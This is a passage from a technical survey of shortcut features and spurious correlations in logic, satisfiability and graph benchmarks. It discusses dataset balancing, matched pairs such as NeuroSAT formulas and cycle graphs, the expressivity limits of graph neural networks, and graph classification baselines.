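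To deal with the other features, they add edited copies of the puzzles instead of discarding originals. Each edit flips the label but keeps features such as the number of rules nearly the same. For example, they add a rule that completes a proof of the query and delete another rule with the same conclusion. A puzzle with many rules, which usually has a true query, can likewise gain a near-copy with a false one.

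The correlation between the number of rules and the label is 0.277 in the original puzzles and −0.247 in the edited ones, so it is only 0.019 in the combined set. The correlation for the number of times the query appears falls from 0.431 to 0.078. A low correlation doesn't guarantee balance, because a feature could still predict "true" at middling values and "false" at both extremes. Vompa and Tammet warn that models may still exploit more complex features.

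Whether the edited puzzles improved transfer depended on whether the model was also learning to write out the steps of forward chaining. For models that learned both to write out the steps and to answer directly, the edited puzzles raised the accuracy of direct answers on LP by 7.1 points on average, within the range of sizes and depths seen in training. For models that learned only to answer directly, the change was −0.6 points, with a wide margin of error. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model which depends entirely on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once they are removed. Learning to write out the steps had a larger effect than the edits, at 18.9 points.

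Even with all of these measures, an eight-layer model reached only 62% on LP at depth 6, where guessing gives 50%, while scoring 95% on RP. Models with many more layers did better, and at 128 layers, direct answers on LP were about as accurate as answers with written-out steps, for depths up to 6. This weakens the idea that leftover confounders explain the whole failure to transfer. Eight layers are enough for six rounds of forward chaining, and BERT has twelve, but a model may need many more layers to learn the algorithm than to run it. Vompa and Tammet say that they can't yet explain why.

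### How much to balance

Natural language researchers have argued about how far balancing should go. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. Even the word "amazing" shouldn't predict that a film review is positive, because a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Formally, if $x_i$ marks the presence of a word and there are two labels, $P(y=1\mid x_i)$ should be 0.5 for every word.

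They also model how human bias breaks this rule. Suppose a person collects reviews from an unbiased source but discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability $r$. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then $1/(2-r)$, or 52.6% for $r=0.1$. In 100 reviews with the word, nobody would notice, since the deviation from 50% is only about half a standard error. In 10,000, it is more than five. Collecting more data the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

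Gardner and colleagues applied this test to SNLI, the language-inference dataset, and found significant deviations for a large number of words, including common ones like "for" and "to". Models had learned these associations. When a model trained on SNLI received a single word as input, it gave a label 8 to 15 points more probability for the words most strongly tied to that label than for the words least tied to it.

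Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is too little and balancing everything is too much. They illustrate the first problem with a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues. But a model that memorises the four pairs can still misread "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" means positive.

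Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but it would also leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the exclusive-or function, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it, so balancing the pairs means giving each pair both labels. They doubt that anyone could find an amount of balancing that removes the spurious correlations and still leaves something to learn, or that it would be desirable. When context is missing, people rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on balanced data wouldn't learn them. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

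Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that a feature's correlation with the label doesn't show whether changing the feature would change the label. If restaurant reviewers praise pizza more often than sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change a sentence's sentiment. Conversely, if reviews say either "is delicious" or "isn't delicious", and negation occurs in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that a designer can identify spurious correlations only by knowing the subject.

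*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label depends on some of the features that researchers call spurious. A good model shouldn't ignore such a feature, and there is no reason to expect it to be uninformative. The number of rules in a logic puzzle is one such feature. Deleting a rule can make a true query false, although the count alone never determines the answer.

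A generated benchmark avoids part of this dispute. The generator's code specifies the target function exactly, so it contains the knowledge that Eisenstein asks for. The predicates in SimpleLogic have no meaning, so balancing them doesn't remove any common-sense knowledge. But the exclusive-or argument still applies in full, because no designer can balance a set of features that together determine the label. Such features can be as simple as edge count and the presence of an isolated node, which together determine whether a four-node graph is connected.

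### Training sets and test sets

Much of the disagreement also depends on whether one balances the training data or the test data. Gardner and colleagues mainly want to measure whether a model understands language, and they add only that one would "presumably" train on such data too. Schwartz and Stanovsky object to balancing training sets. They recommend large test sets for evaluation, and their argument about default knowledge is compatible with balancing those.

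Balancing the training set changes what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence of this is the rise from 57.3% to 68.1% on LP, a test set they hadn't balanced. Balancing the test set rules out some explanations of the model's score without changing the model. If every number of rules occurs equally often with each label, a model that uses only that number will score 50%, so a score of 88% must come from something else, possibly another confounder.

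György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that the SimpleLogic failure is an example of a deeper problem. Ordinary training minimises the average error over some distribution of inputs, but for logic or arithmetic, they say, the goal should be *exact learning*, which means being correct on every valid input. The edge-count rule for four-node graphs fails by that standard because it is always wrong on the triangle graphs. A balanced dataset is just another distribution, and good results on a few distributions don't guarantee good results on the next. They call for new learning algorithms rather than better datasets. Evaluators, though, can't check exactness on any but the smallest problems, since no one can test a model on $10^{57}$ graphs.

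Balancing a test set also takes much less computation than balancing a training set, because it needs far fewer items. With $k=100$, a balanced test set of 5,000 puzzles requires generating 500,000, fewer than the 560,000 in the original RP. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report, this would take about two hours. Evaluators who do this should still report the score on the unbalanced test. The BERT trained on RP scores 95.5% at depth 6 on puzzles as the generator produces them, and 88.3% when the number of rules no longer helps on most of them.

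## Building pairs that agree on everything except the label

Balancing discards surplus items after the generator has produced them. A designer can instead build items in pairs that have opposite labels but the same value for every feature on a chosen list. Two such items form a *matched pair*, and a dataset made up of matched pairs needs no balancing on the listed features.

The proof is short. Let $v(x)$ stand for the values of the listed features on input $x$. Each pair contains an input $a$ with label 1 and an input $b$ with label 0, and $v(a)=v(b)$. Pick any value $v$, and let $m_v$ be the number of pairs that have it. These pairs contribute $m_v$ inputs with label 1 and $m_v$ with label 0, and no other input has this value, so

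$$P(y=1\mid v)=\frac{m_v}{2m_v}=\frac12 .$$

The label is therefore independent of $v$. It is also independent of anything a model could compute from $v$, because a function of $v$ can only merge groups in which half the labels are already 1. The nuisance-only accuracy of the entire list is exactly 50% in the dataset itself, not just on average over many datasets. A fixed rule that uses only the listed features gives both partners the same answer, so it gets exactly one of each pair right.

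Resampling needs more data with each added feature, as in the logic puzzles. Matched pairs make the label independent of all the shared features jointly, and ten features need no more data than one. It is hard to find an edit that changes the label but none of the listed features, and sometimes none exists. On four nodes, for instance, no connected graph matches a disconnected one in both edge count and whether it has an isolated node.

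The proof doesn't cover combinations of a shared feature with an unshared one. Suppose partners have the same number of nodes but different numbers of triangles. If the connected partner has more triangles in small graphs and fewer in large ones, the triangle count alone may not predict the label, but the node and triangle counts together will.

Pairs can also come from existing data. In *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026) trained a classifier to tell which of two collections of molecules a graph came from. They drew the graphs in pairs that agreed on the number of nodes, the number of edges and the average squared degree, so the classifier could not use these numbers or anything derived from them, such as density. It was still right 58% to 89% of the time using other properties, depending on the two collections. Such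 matching works only where the collections overlap, and von Moos and colleagues had to leave out combinations with fewer than 400 matches.

### Swapping two edges

For connectivity, degrees are the obvious features to match first, because so many of the shortcuts depend on them. Take two separate triangles, one on the nodes $a$, $b$, $c$ and the other on $d$, $e$, $f$. Remove the edges $ab$ and $de$, and add $ad$ and $be$. Each of these four nodes loses one edge and gains one, so no degree changes. The result is the single cycle $a$–$d$–$f$–$e$–$b$–$c$–$a$.

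A six-node cycle and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has degree 2. So they agree on density, average degree, the number of isolated nodes and any other function of the degrees, but only the cycle is connected.

The same swap connects any graph with exactly two components if one of the removed edges lies on a cycle. Removing that edge leaves its component connected, and the two new edges attach the rest of the graph to it. For example, the swap turns a triangle and a separate edge into a five-node path.

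Some graphs have no partner. A disconnected graph without cycles has fewer edges than any connected graph with the same number of nodes. A star has no disconnected partner because its hub has an edge to every other node, and any graph with such a node is connected. A benchmark of swapped pairs therefore doesn't test a model on these graphs.

The six-node example still contains a shortcut, since one graph has two triangles and the other has none. Longer cycles remove it. Two cycles of length $n$ and one cycle of length $2n$ both have $2n$ nodes of degree 2, and neither graph contains a triangle if $n$ is at least 4. The graphs still differ in the number of cycles of length $n$, but finding such a cycle requires following $n$ edges.

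### One long cycle or two short ones

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a learning task. Each item is a graph on $2n$ nodes and a question about whether a path links two of them. In half of the items, the graph is two cycles of length $n$, with one of the queried nodes in each. In the other half, it is a single cycle of length $2n$, with the queried nodes $n$ edges apart.

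Abbe and colleagues designed the task after an experiment with random graphs, each with 24 nodes and 24 directed edges. Half of the questions were about unconnected nodes and half about nodes one to four steps apart. A transformer reached about 80% accuracy. They then tested it on graphs of the same size made up only of cycles, where the two nodes were either on opposite sides of one cycle or in two separate cycles half as long. The model answered "connected" every time and scored 50%, even when the nodes were only two steps apart.

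A simple rule explains the 80%. It predicts "not connected" if the first node has no outgoing edge or the second has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise. It is right about 82% of the time on the random graphs, slightly more often than the transformer. It is always right when the nodes are connected, since a path has to leave the first node and enter the second. On the cycle graphs it always predicts "connected", as the transformer did.

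Training on the cycle task itself removes this shortcut, but the models then had trouble learning anything. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10 to 85 million parameters on new graphs at every step, and the number of steps needed grew roughly exponentially with $n$. For $n = 7$ and above, the smallest model had not learned the task after 100,000 steps of 512 graphs each, though a graph with $n = 7$ has only 14 nodes.

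Their explanation uses the *globality degree*, which is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that a model must consider together, along with how often each token occurs, to gain any useful information about the label. Random graphs have a low globality degree because a few edges at the two nodes already help. In the cycle task, any $n-1$ edges have the same distribution whether there is one cycle or two, so the globality degree is at least $n$. Matching the graphs this closely removed the shortcuts, along with every small clue that training could build on.

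Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to beat chance only when the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. Their proof that training fails covers only a variant of the task, with one cycle against three, and relies on technical assumptions. They describe an obstacle to learning, not a limit on what a transformer can compute. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) constructs a two-layer transformer that distinguishes one cycle from two, provided the size of its internal vectors grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

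Easier examples help a great deal. When Abbe and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of all sizes from 2 to 7, the model learned the sizes in order of difficulty and began to beat chance on size 7 within 30,000 steps. The model also succeeded when it was trained to write out the nodes it visits as it follows the cycle from the first node. Each step then depends on only a few tokens.

A model trained this way can still overfit the number of steps. In one experiment, every graph had 24 nodes, and the written search took 6 steps in training but 12 in the test. The model was soon perfect on the training distribution but failed the test. It generalised when Abbe and colleagues restricted its attention so that each step depended only on the question and the previous step.

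Matched pairs are therefore more useful for testing than for training. If a network trained on random graphs fails the two-chain test, it has learned something other than connectivity. The same failure is harder to interpret after training only on cycle pairs, because the network may never have begun to learn. The family of graphs matters in other experiments too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grid graphs and poor generalisation on graphs made of disconnected chains.

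### Satisfiability pairs

An older experiment on logical formulas shows that a network can learn from matched pairs alone. Each formula is a list of *clauses* over variables that can be true or false. A clause is a set of *literals*, each of which is a variable or its negation. An assignment of truth values satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of its literals true, and a formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment satisfies every clause.

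Every added clause rules out some assignments, so the number of clauses predicts the label much as edge count predicts connectivity. Large random formulas with three literals per clause are nearly always satisfiable below about 4.26 clauses per variable and nearly always unsatisfiable above it. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) warns that a model could score well by using this ratio alone, and uses pairs of formulas that differ in one literal to prevent this.

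These pairs originated with NeuroSAT, a neural network that Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) presented in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*. Their generator adds random clauses one at a time and checks the formula with a conventional solver after each. It stops at the first clause $c_m$ that makes the formula unsatisfiable. The satisfiable partner is the same formula with one literal of $c_m$ negated.

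The partner is always satisfiable. The formula was satisfiable before $c_m$ was added, so some assignment satisfies the first $m-1$ clauses. This assignment must make every literal in $c_m$ false, because otherwise it would satisfy the complete formula, which is unsatisfiable. Negating any one of those literals makes it true, so the assignment satisfies the edited clause and all the others.

For example, only the assignment that makes both variables true satisfies the three clauses ($x$ or $y$), ($x$ or not $y$) and (not $x$ or $y$). Adding (not $x$ or not $y$) leaves no satisfying assignment. If the generator changes "not $x$" to "$x$" in that last clause, the original assignment satisfies all four clauses.

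The partners have the same number of variables, number of clauses, clause lengths and number of occurrences of each variable, but they differ in how often each variable is negated. In the example, each variable in the unsatisfiable formula occurs twice negated and twice unnegated, while in its partner $x$ occurs once negated and three times unnegated. A rule that labels a formula satisfiable whenever these two counts are unequal for some variable would get both right.

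Larger formulas have a weaker version of this cue. The assignment that satisfies the first $m-1$ clauses tends to agree with the more common form of each variable, because every clause needs a true literal. The last clause contains only literals that this assignment makes false, so flipping one usually makes the common form slightly more common. Selsam and colleagues' test formulas have 40 variables, almost 200 clauses and roughly a thousand literals, so one flip barely changes the share of literals that are in their variable's more common form. By a rough estimate, that share alone would classify at most about 52% of the formulas correctly.

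Clause position could make the cue stronger. The edited clause comes last in both partners, so position alone doesn't predict the label, but a model could learn to compare the last clause with the rest. If all the literals in the last clause have the less common form, the formula is more likely to be unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT can't single out the last clause because it represents the formula as an unordered graph of literals and clauses. Anyone who gives such pairs to a language model as text should shuffle the clauses first.

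After training on millions of these formulas, NeuroSAT classified 85% of the test set correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could also read a satisfying assignment out of the network's internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. This is much better evidence than the accuracy, because counting clauses or negations wouldn't produce a satisfying assignment. An LSTM, a network that reads its input in sequence, couldn't get above 50% even on its training set. Selsam and colleagues varied the number of variables from 10 to 40 during training to speed up learning, which may have provided easier examples like those that helped with the cycle task.

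### Scoring both partners together

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested language models on similar pairs. They first tried random formulas with 75 variables. Most models were right nearly every time at 3.5 clauses per variable and wrong nearly every time at 5 or more, because they called almost every formula satisfiable.

The paired test uses unsatisfiable formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, each matched with a satisfiable partner made by a single edit. A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both formulas correctly. If it is right on a share $r_S$ of the satisfiable formulas and $r_U$ of the unsatisfiable ones, its paired score lies between $\max(0,\,r_S+r_U-1)$ and $\min(r_S,r_U)$. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% and a paired score of zero, as does any fixed rule that uses only features the partners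 share. A separate coin flip for each formula gives a paired score of 25% on average.

With 25 or more variables, all models except GPT-5 were about 50% accurate, and their paired scores were often below 20%. A model with about 50% accuracy and a paired score below 20% gave the same answer to both partners in more than 60% of pairs. GPT-5, the best model in the study, had a paired score of 79% at 25 variables. Its score dropped to 35% at 50 variables, but about 80% of its runs didn't finish, so that figure is very uncertain.

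Zhang and colleagues regard a low paired score as a sign of shallow heuristics. A low score does show that the model hasn't solved the task, but a model that searches properly and stops early would also give both items in a pair the same answer.

### When no weights can separate the pair

A third possible cause of failure is that the network's architecture makes the two inputs look identical. *Colour refinement*, a procedure for comparing graphs, shows when this happens. It gives every node the same colour, then recolours each node in rounds, based on the node's current colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. If the two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs.

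After one round, each node's colour corresponds to its degree. The five-node path and the triangle beside a separate edge still have the same colour counts, but the second round separates them, because the degree-1 nodes in the path have neighbours of degree 2, while those in the separate edge have only each other. The procedure never separates the six-node cycle from the two triangles, because every node has two neighbours of the same colour as itself, so all nodes receive the same new colour in every round.

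A standard graph neural network, also called a message-passing network, works in the same way, with vectors instead of colours. If every node in these two graphs starts with the same vector, all the nodes still share one vector after each layer. The network then combines six copies of that vector for each graph, so it gives both graphs the same answer whatever its weights are. No training data can raise its accuracy on this pair above 50%.

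The limit also applies to tasks other than connectivity, such as counting triangles. A network of this kind must give the same count for both graphs, though one has two triangles and the other has none. *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 submitted networks on counting triangles in synthetic graphs. The mean error was 0.71 for graph networks and 0.38 for networks that also operate on larger groups of nodes. Several graph networks that received extra structural information had errors below 0.38.

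The limit applies only when nodes start with identical vectors, so a designer can avoid it by giving them different ones. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives each node a unique identifier. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead adds numbers that describe where nodes lie in the graph as a whole, and finds that a single message-passing layer then separates most pairs that colour refinement can't. A language model's input includes the nodes' names, so the limit doesn't apply to it either.

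An evaluator should run colour refinement on the test pairs before concluding that a graph network learned a shortcut. If colour refinement separates the pairs, the architecture could in principle have separated them too, given enough layers.

### Benchmarks for telling graphs apart

Researchers have built benchmarks from such pairs to measure *expressivity*, meaning which graphs a network can tell apart with some choice of weights. *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) reviews the early benchmarks and finds that they contain very few different graphs. CSL's 150 graphs are 15 relabelled copies of each of ten graphs, all with 41 nodes of degree 4. EXP's 600 pairs are built around only three substantially different pairs. Many newer networks score close to 100% on both benchmarks.

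Wang and Zhang's own benchmark, BREC, has 800 different graphs arranged in 400 pairs that colour refinement cannot separate. They train a new network on each pair solely to make its outputs for the two graphs differ. The network passes if these outputs differ by more than its outputs for copies of the same graph with the nodes reordered. Without this comparison, a network that responded to the arbitrary order of the nodes would appear to separate every pair.

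| Method | What it keeps track of | Pairs separated, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour refinement | single nodes | 0 |
| I²-GNN, best graph network in Wang and Zhang's study | nodes within subgraphs | 281 |
| Four graph invariants | four numbers for the entire graph | 292 |
| FloydNet | pairs of nodes | 270 |
| 3-FloydNet | groups of three nodes | 380 |
| 4-FloydNet | groups of four nodes | 399 |

The last three results come from Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), in *FloydNet*. Some versions of colour refinement colour pairs or larger groups of nodes instead of single ones, and Yu and colleagues prove that each FloydNet can separate no more graphs than the corresponding version. On BREC, each separates exactly the same pairs as that version, so the score measures the architecture almost perfectly. (Yu and colleagues list ordinary message passing as below 20%, but with identical starting vectors the figure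 should be zero.) But larger groups need much more computation, because the number of groups of four grows with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

The four invariants are from von Moos and colleagues, who separated 73% of the pairs without training. One of the four is the graph's radius, the smallest distance within which some node can reach all the others. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different property, based on the shortest cycles through each edge. In 90 of the BREC pairs, both graphs have the same value of this property on every edge, and the method separates none of them. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) finds that degree alone separates almost no BREC pairs. The independence proof leads us to expect both results for features that partners share.

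Solving BREC with four numbers is legitimate, because the benchmark tests only whether a method can detect some difference between two graphs. A high score therefore doesn't show that a network can learn connectivity or any other particular rule. It also provides no evidence about how the network would do on new graphs, since Wang and Zhang train and test on the same pair.

### Faults in matched datasets

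The independence proof assumes that both partners are present, but a random split into training and test items can separate them. Suppose only one pair in a dataset has 30 edges, and its connected member is in the training set while the other is in the test set. A model that learns "30 edges means connected" will get the test item wrong. If this happens often, a model that relies on shared features can score *below* 50%. Splitting by pair prevents this because it keeps both partners in the same set. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026), which uses the NeuroSAT generator, counts its sets in pairs, with 80,000 for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. Pairs derived from the same original graph should also stay together.

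Filtering can also break up pairs. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) makes an unsatisfiable set of sentences satisfiable by reversing one implication. It also describes filtering out unsatisfiable problems with short proofs, then removing satisfiable ones at random to keep the proportions the same. In a matched dataset, this would rebalance the labels but not the features. If short proofs are more common in short problems, the remaining unsatisfiable problems will be longer on average than the satisfiable ones. To keep the features balanced too, the designer has to remove the partner of each rejected item.

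Edits can also leave traces. When the first two kinds of edit failed, Zhang and colleagues deleted a clause, so in those pairs the satisfiable formula has one fewer clause. If a generator joins two dense components by swapping one edge from each, the connected graph has two dense halves with only two edges between them, a shape that is rare in ordinary random graphs. And if the generator writes the new edges at the end of the list, a language model can recognise the edited graph from the edge order alone.

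One remedy is to apply many more random swaps to both partners, rejecting any that change the label, and then shuffle the order of the edge list. These steps keep the degrees matched. Another is to start from a connected graph in half of the pairs and a disconnected one in the other half. A designer can check the result by training a classifier on features that the partners don't share, such as triangle counts or each edge's position in the list.

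Tightly matched inputs are often unlike anything the model has seen, and this is the hardest fault to remove. Random sampling hardly ever produces graphs made up entirely of cycles of equal length, or large unsatisfiable formulas with only 3.5 clauses per variable. A model that scores 50% on such inputs may be using a shortcut, or it may just handle unfamiliar inputs badly. Abbe and colleagues therefore also looked at their model's answers on ordinary random graphs. In almost all cases where it answered "not connected", the first node had no outgoing edge or the second had no incoming edge.

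## Graph classification: simple counts and adjustable correlations

Researchers usually compare graph neural networks on collections of real graphs rather than on matched pairs. The graphs represent molecules, proteins or social networks, and the model has to classify each one, for example by whether a molecule acts against HIV. Because nobody wrote the rule that fixes these labels, researchers can't work out in advance how accurate a shortcut would be, but they can easily measure how well a simple count predicts the class. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this with a single number per graph, then wrote a generator that lets the designer choose how strongly such numbers correlate with the label.

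### Predicting the class from average degree

Li and colleagues' baseline is a small multilayer perceptron that receives only the average degree of the graph. They compared it on 16 datasets with two graph neural networks and with graph kernels, which measure how similar two graphs are by comparing small patterns in them. To test structure alone, they replaced the real node features with artificial ones, such as each node's degree or random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the datasets.

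| Dataset | Domain | Classes | Average degree only | Best graph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B | social networks | 2 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| COLLAB | social networks | 3 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| REDDIT-B | social networks | 2 | 58.3 | 89.1 |
| MUTAG | molecules | 2 | 79.2 | 86.7 |
| NCI1 | molecules | 2 | 50.6 | 75.6 |
| HIV | molecules | 2 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| PPA | proteins | 37 | 9.3 | 66.7 |

On IMDB-B, the best graph method is 0.2 points better than average degree, while on REDDIT-B it is almost 31 points better. In a second comparison, the networks received the real node features and the baseline received node features without the edges. The baseline did better on two protein datasets and on AIDS, a set of molecules (99.1% to 95.7%). On MNIST, whose graphs come from images of handwritten digits, it scored 24.1% and the best network scored 78.5%. Li and colleagues treat a gap of less than ten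 points as too small to separate graph methods from simple baselines, and about half of the 16 datasets have a gap that small.

A raw gap has a drawback, because it treats a rise from 50% to 60% like a rise from 80% to 90%. Li and colleagues therefore define a score for the *effectiveness* of a dataset. If $\delta$ is the gap, $R$ the lower of the two accuracies and $C$ the number of classes, each comparison contributes

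$$\frac{\delta}{R\,(C-1)}\cdot\frac{1-R}{1-1/C}.$$

With two classes, going from 50% to 60% gives 0.2 and going from 80% to 90% gives 0.05. The structural comparison contributes about 0.001 for IMDB-B and 0.44 for REDDIT-B.

REDDIT-B has a high score because its baseline is weak. Akula and colleagues described each graph by 48 numbers, including the counts of nodes, edges and triangles, the spread of the degrees, and a few eigenvalues. They trained two standard classifiers on these numbers, without a graph network, and the average accuracy on REDDIT-B was 89.0%, equal to that of the best network in Li and colleagues' comparison. With only 20 of the numbers, all ordinary statistics such as size, density and degree, the accuracy was 85.8%.

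So REDDIT-B can show that a model uses more than average degree, but not that it uses more than a short list of summary statistics. This doesn't make the dataset faulty, because those statistics may well describe what really distinguishes the two kinds of discussion. Real data has no written target function that could settle which properties are nuisance features.

### Why 96.5% on HIV says little

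The degree baseline probably learned nothing about molecules from HIV, even though its accuracy there is higher than any method's on REDDIT-B. If 3.5% of the molecules are active, always answering "inactive" is right 96.5% of the time. The baseline's accuracy varied by only about 0.01 points between test folds, as one would expect from a constant answer.

The best network scored 96.74% and the baseline 96.49%. The difference is only 0.25 percentage points, but the network misclassified about 7% fewer molecules than the baseline, which got 3.51% wrong.

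A better measure for such data is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen active molecule than to a randomly chosen inactive one. A constant answer gets 0.5 however rare the active molecules are. When Li and colleagues switched from accuracy to AUC, most other two-class datasets changed little, but the effectiveness of the HIV dataset rose from nearly 0 to 0.4, which shows that it had looked useless because of the measure.

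### A generator with chosen correlations

To find out why simple baselines do so well, Li and colleagues correlated the labels of nine datasets with eight properties. These were the number of nodes, the number of edges, the average degree, the number of cycles of each length from three to six, and the *clustering coefficient*, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are connected to each other. Node and edge counts had correlations with the label above 0.2 in most datasets, and often above 0.4.

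With a correlation of 0.4, a guesser who sees only that property is right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that the two classes are equally common and that the property follows a normal distribution with the same spread in each.

Real datasets come with whatever correlations they happen to have, so Li and colleagues built a generator to vary them. It works backwards, from properties to label to graph:

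1. The designer picks some properties, the distribution of each, and the correlation $r_k$ that property $k$ should have with the label. The squares of these correlations may add up to at most 1.
2. For each graph, the program independently draws a value $n_k$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every property, and rescales it to the range the designer wants.
3. It mixes the values with random noise $n_0$ to get a continuous label:
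$$Y=\sigma\Big(\sum_k r_k n_k+n_0\sqrt{1-\sum_k r_k^2}\Big).$$
4. It rescales $Y$ to lie between 0 and 1 and rounds it to one of the classes.
5. It builds a graph that has the chosen property values and attaches the label.

The formula gives the right correlations because the draws are independent and the squares of their weights add up to 1, so $Y$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. Only one term varies with $n_k$, and its covariance with $n_k$ is $\sigma r_k$. Dividing by the standard deviations, $\sigma$ and 1, gives the correlation, $r_k$. In one example, Li and colleagues use the correlations −0.7, 0.1 and 0.7. Their squares add up to 0.99, so the noise has a weight of only 0.1.

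Rounding weakens the correlations somewhat. If all the variables are normally distributed and the program splits $Y$ in the middle to make two classes, each correlation is multiplied by about 0.8, so a requested 0.9 becomes 0.72. The best guess of the class from that property is then right 86% of the time, compared with 53% at a requested correlation of 0.1.

### Syn-Degree and Syn-CC

Li and colleagues used this method to make two series of two-class datasets from random graphs in which each pair of nodes has an edge with the same probability. Each series has nine datasets of 4,096 graphs. In Syn-Degree, the correlations of the label with average degree and with the clustering coefficient both range from 0.1 to 0.9. In Syn-CC, the correlation with average degree is always 0, and the correlation with the clustering coefficient ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

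On Syn-Degree, the accuracies of the degree baseline and GIN, one of the two graph networks, rose together and stayed nearly equal. On Syn-CC, the baseline stayed at chance while GIN's accuracy rose with the correlation. Li and colleagues conclude that GIN captures both degree and clustering.

The conclusion about clustering is doubtful, because average degree probably changes along with it. In a random graph with $n$ nodes and edge probability $p$, the average degree is about $(n-1)p$ and the clustering coefficient is about $p$, so for graphs of a fixed size each nearly determines the other. That also explains how both can have a correlation of 0.9 with the label in Syn-Degree. If the two properties were uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the label could add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.62.

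The program has to change the number of nodes to vary clustering while keeping average degree fixed, as Syn-CC requires. With an average degree of 6, a clustering coefficient of 0.3 needs about 21 nodes and one of 0.6 needs about 11. If the graphs are plain random graphs, the class with more clustering therefore has smaller graphs, and GIN could do well by estimating their size. The baseline can't reveal this because it receives only the average degree, but it would if it also received the number of nodes.

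Checking the correlations of the finished graphs wouldn't be a complete safeguard, because a correlation of zero doesn't imply independence. Suppose a quarter of the graphs have 10 nodes, half have 20 and a quarter have 30, and the label is 1 exactly when a graph has 20 nodes. The average size is 20 in both classes, so the correlation between size and label is zero. Yet size predicts the label perfectly, and its nuisance-only accuracy is 100%. (Within Li and colleagues' formula, a property with $r_k=0$ really is independent of the label, because the formula doesn't use it. The problem arises for properties that the formula leaves out, such as the number of nodes.)

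The generator also has no target function apart from the statistics. It computes the label from a few numbers and some noise before the graph exists, so a model can do no better than estimate those numbers well. Raising $r$ makes the task less noisy, but it never creates a conflict between a shortcut and an intended rule. Syn-CC can measure whether a network picks up one statistic if the designer controls the others, but not whether the network would prefer that statistic to a structural rule that is always right.

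### Spurious-Motif: a rule and a distractor

Spurious-Motif, a benchmark from 2022, does set the two against each other. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes each graph as a small pattern, the *motif*, attached to a larger *base*. The motif is a cycle, a "house" or a "crane", and it alone determines the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel.

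Each motif has one matching base. The generator picks a motif, then picks the matching base with probability $b$ and each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. At $b=0.9$, for example, 90% of the cycles come with a tree, 5% with a ladder and 5% with a wheel. At $b=1/3$, all three bases are equally likely for every motif, so the base is useless for predicting the motif.

If the motifs are equally common, the nuisance-only accuracy of the base is $b$. At $b=0.9$, a model that uses only the base would be right on 90% of the training graphs. The test set always has $b=1/3$, so the same model would be right on a third of it, and the other two thirds are conflict items. Varying $b$ in training changes only how useful the shortcut is there, and the target function stays the same.

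Cai and colleagues tested methods for finding the part of a graph that matters for classifying it. In GSAT, one network gives each edge a score between 0 and 1, and a second network classifies the graph with its edges weighted by these scores. The networks can be GIN or LE. Cai and colleagues add "self-reflection", which feeds the weighted graph back into the first network to score the edges again, and a version that also fine-tunes the networks for this repeated scoring. Each dataset has 18,000 graphs. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs.

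| Method | Trained at $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| GSAT with GIN | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| GSAT with LE | 42.6 | 45.8 | 41.3 |
| GSAT with LE, self-reflection and fine-tuning | 54.4 | 58.0 | 43.5 |

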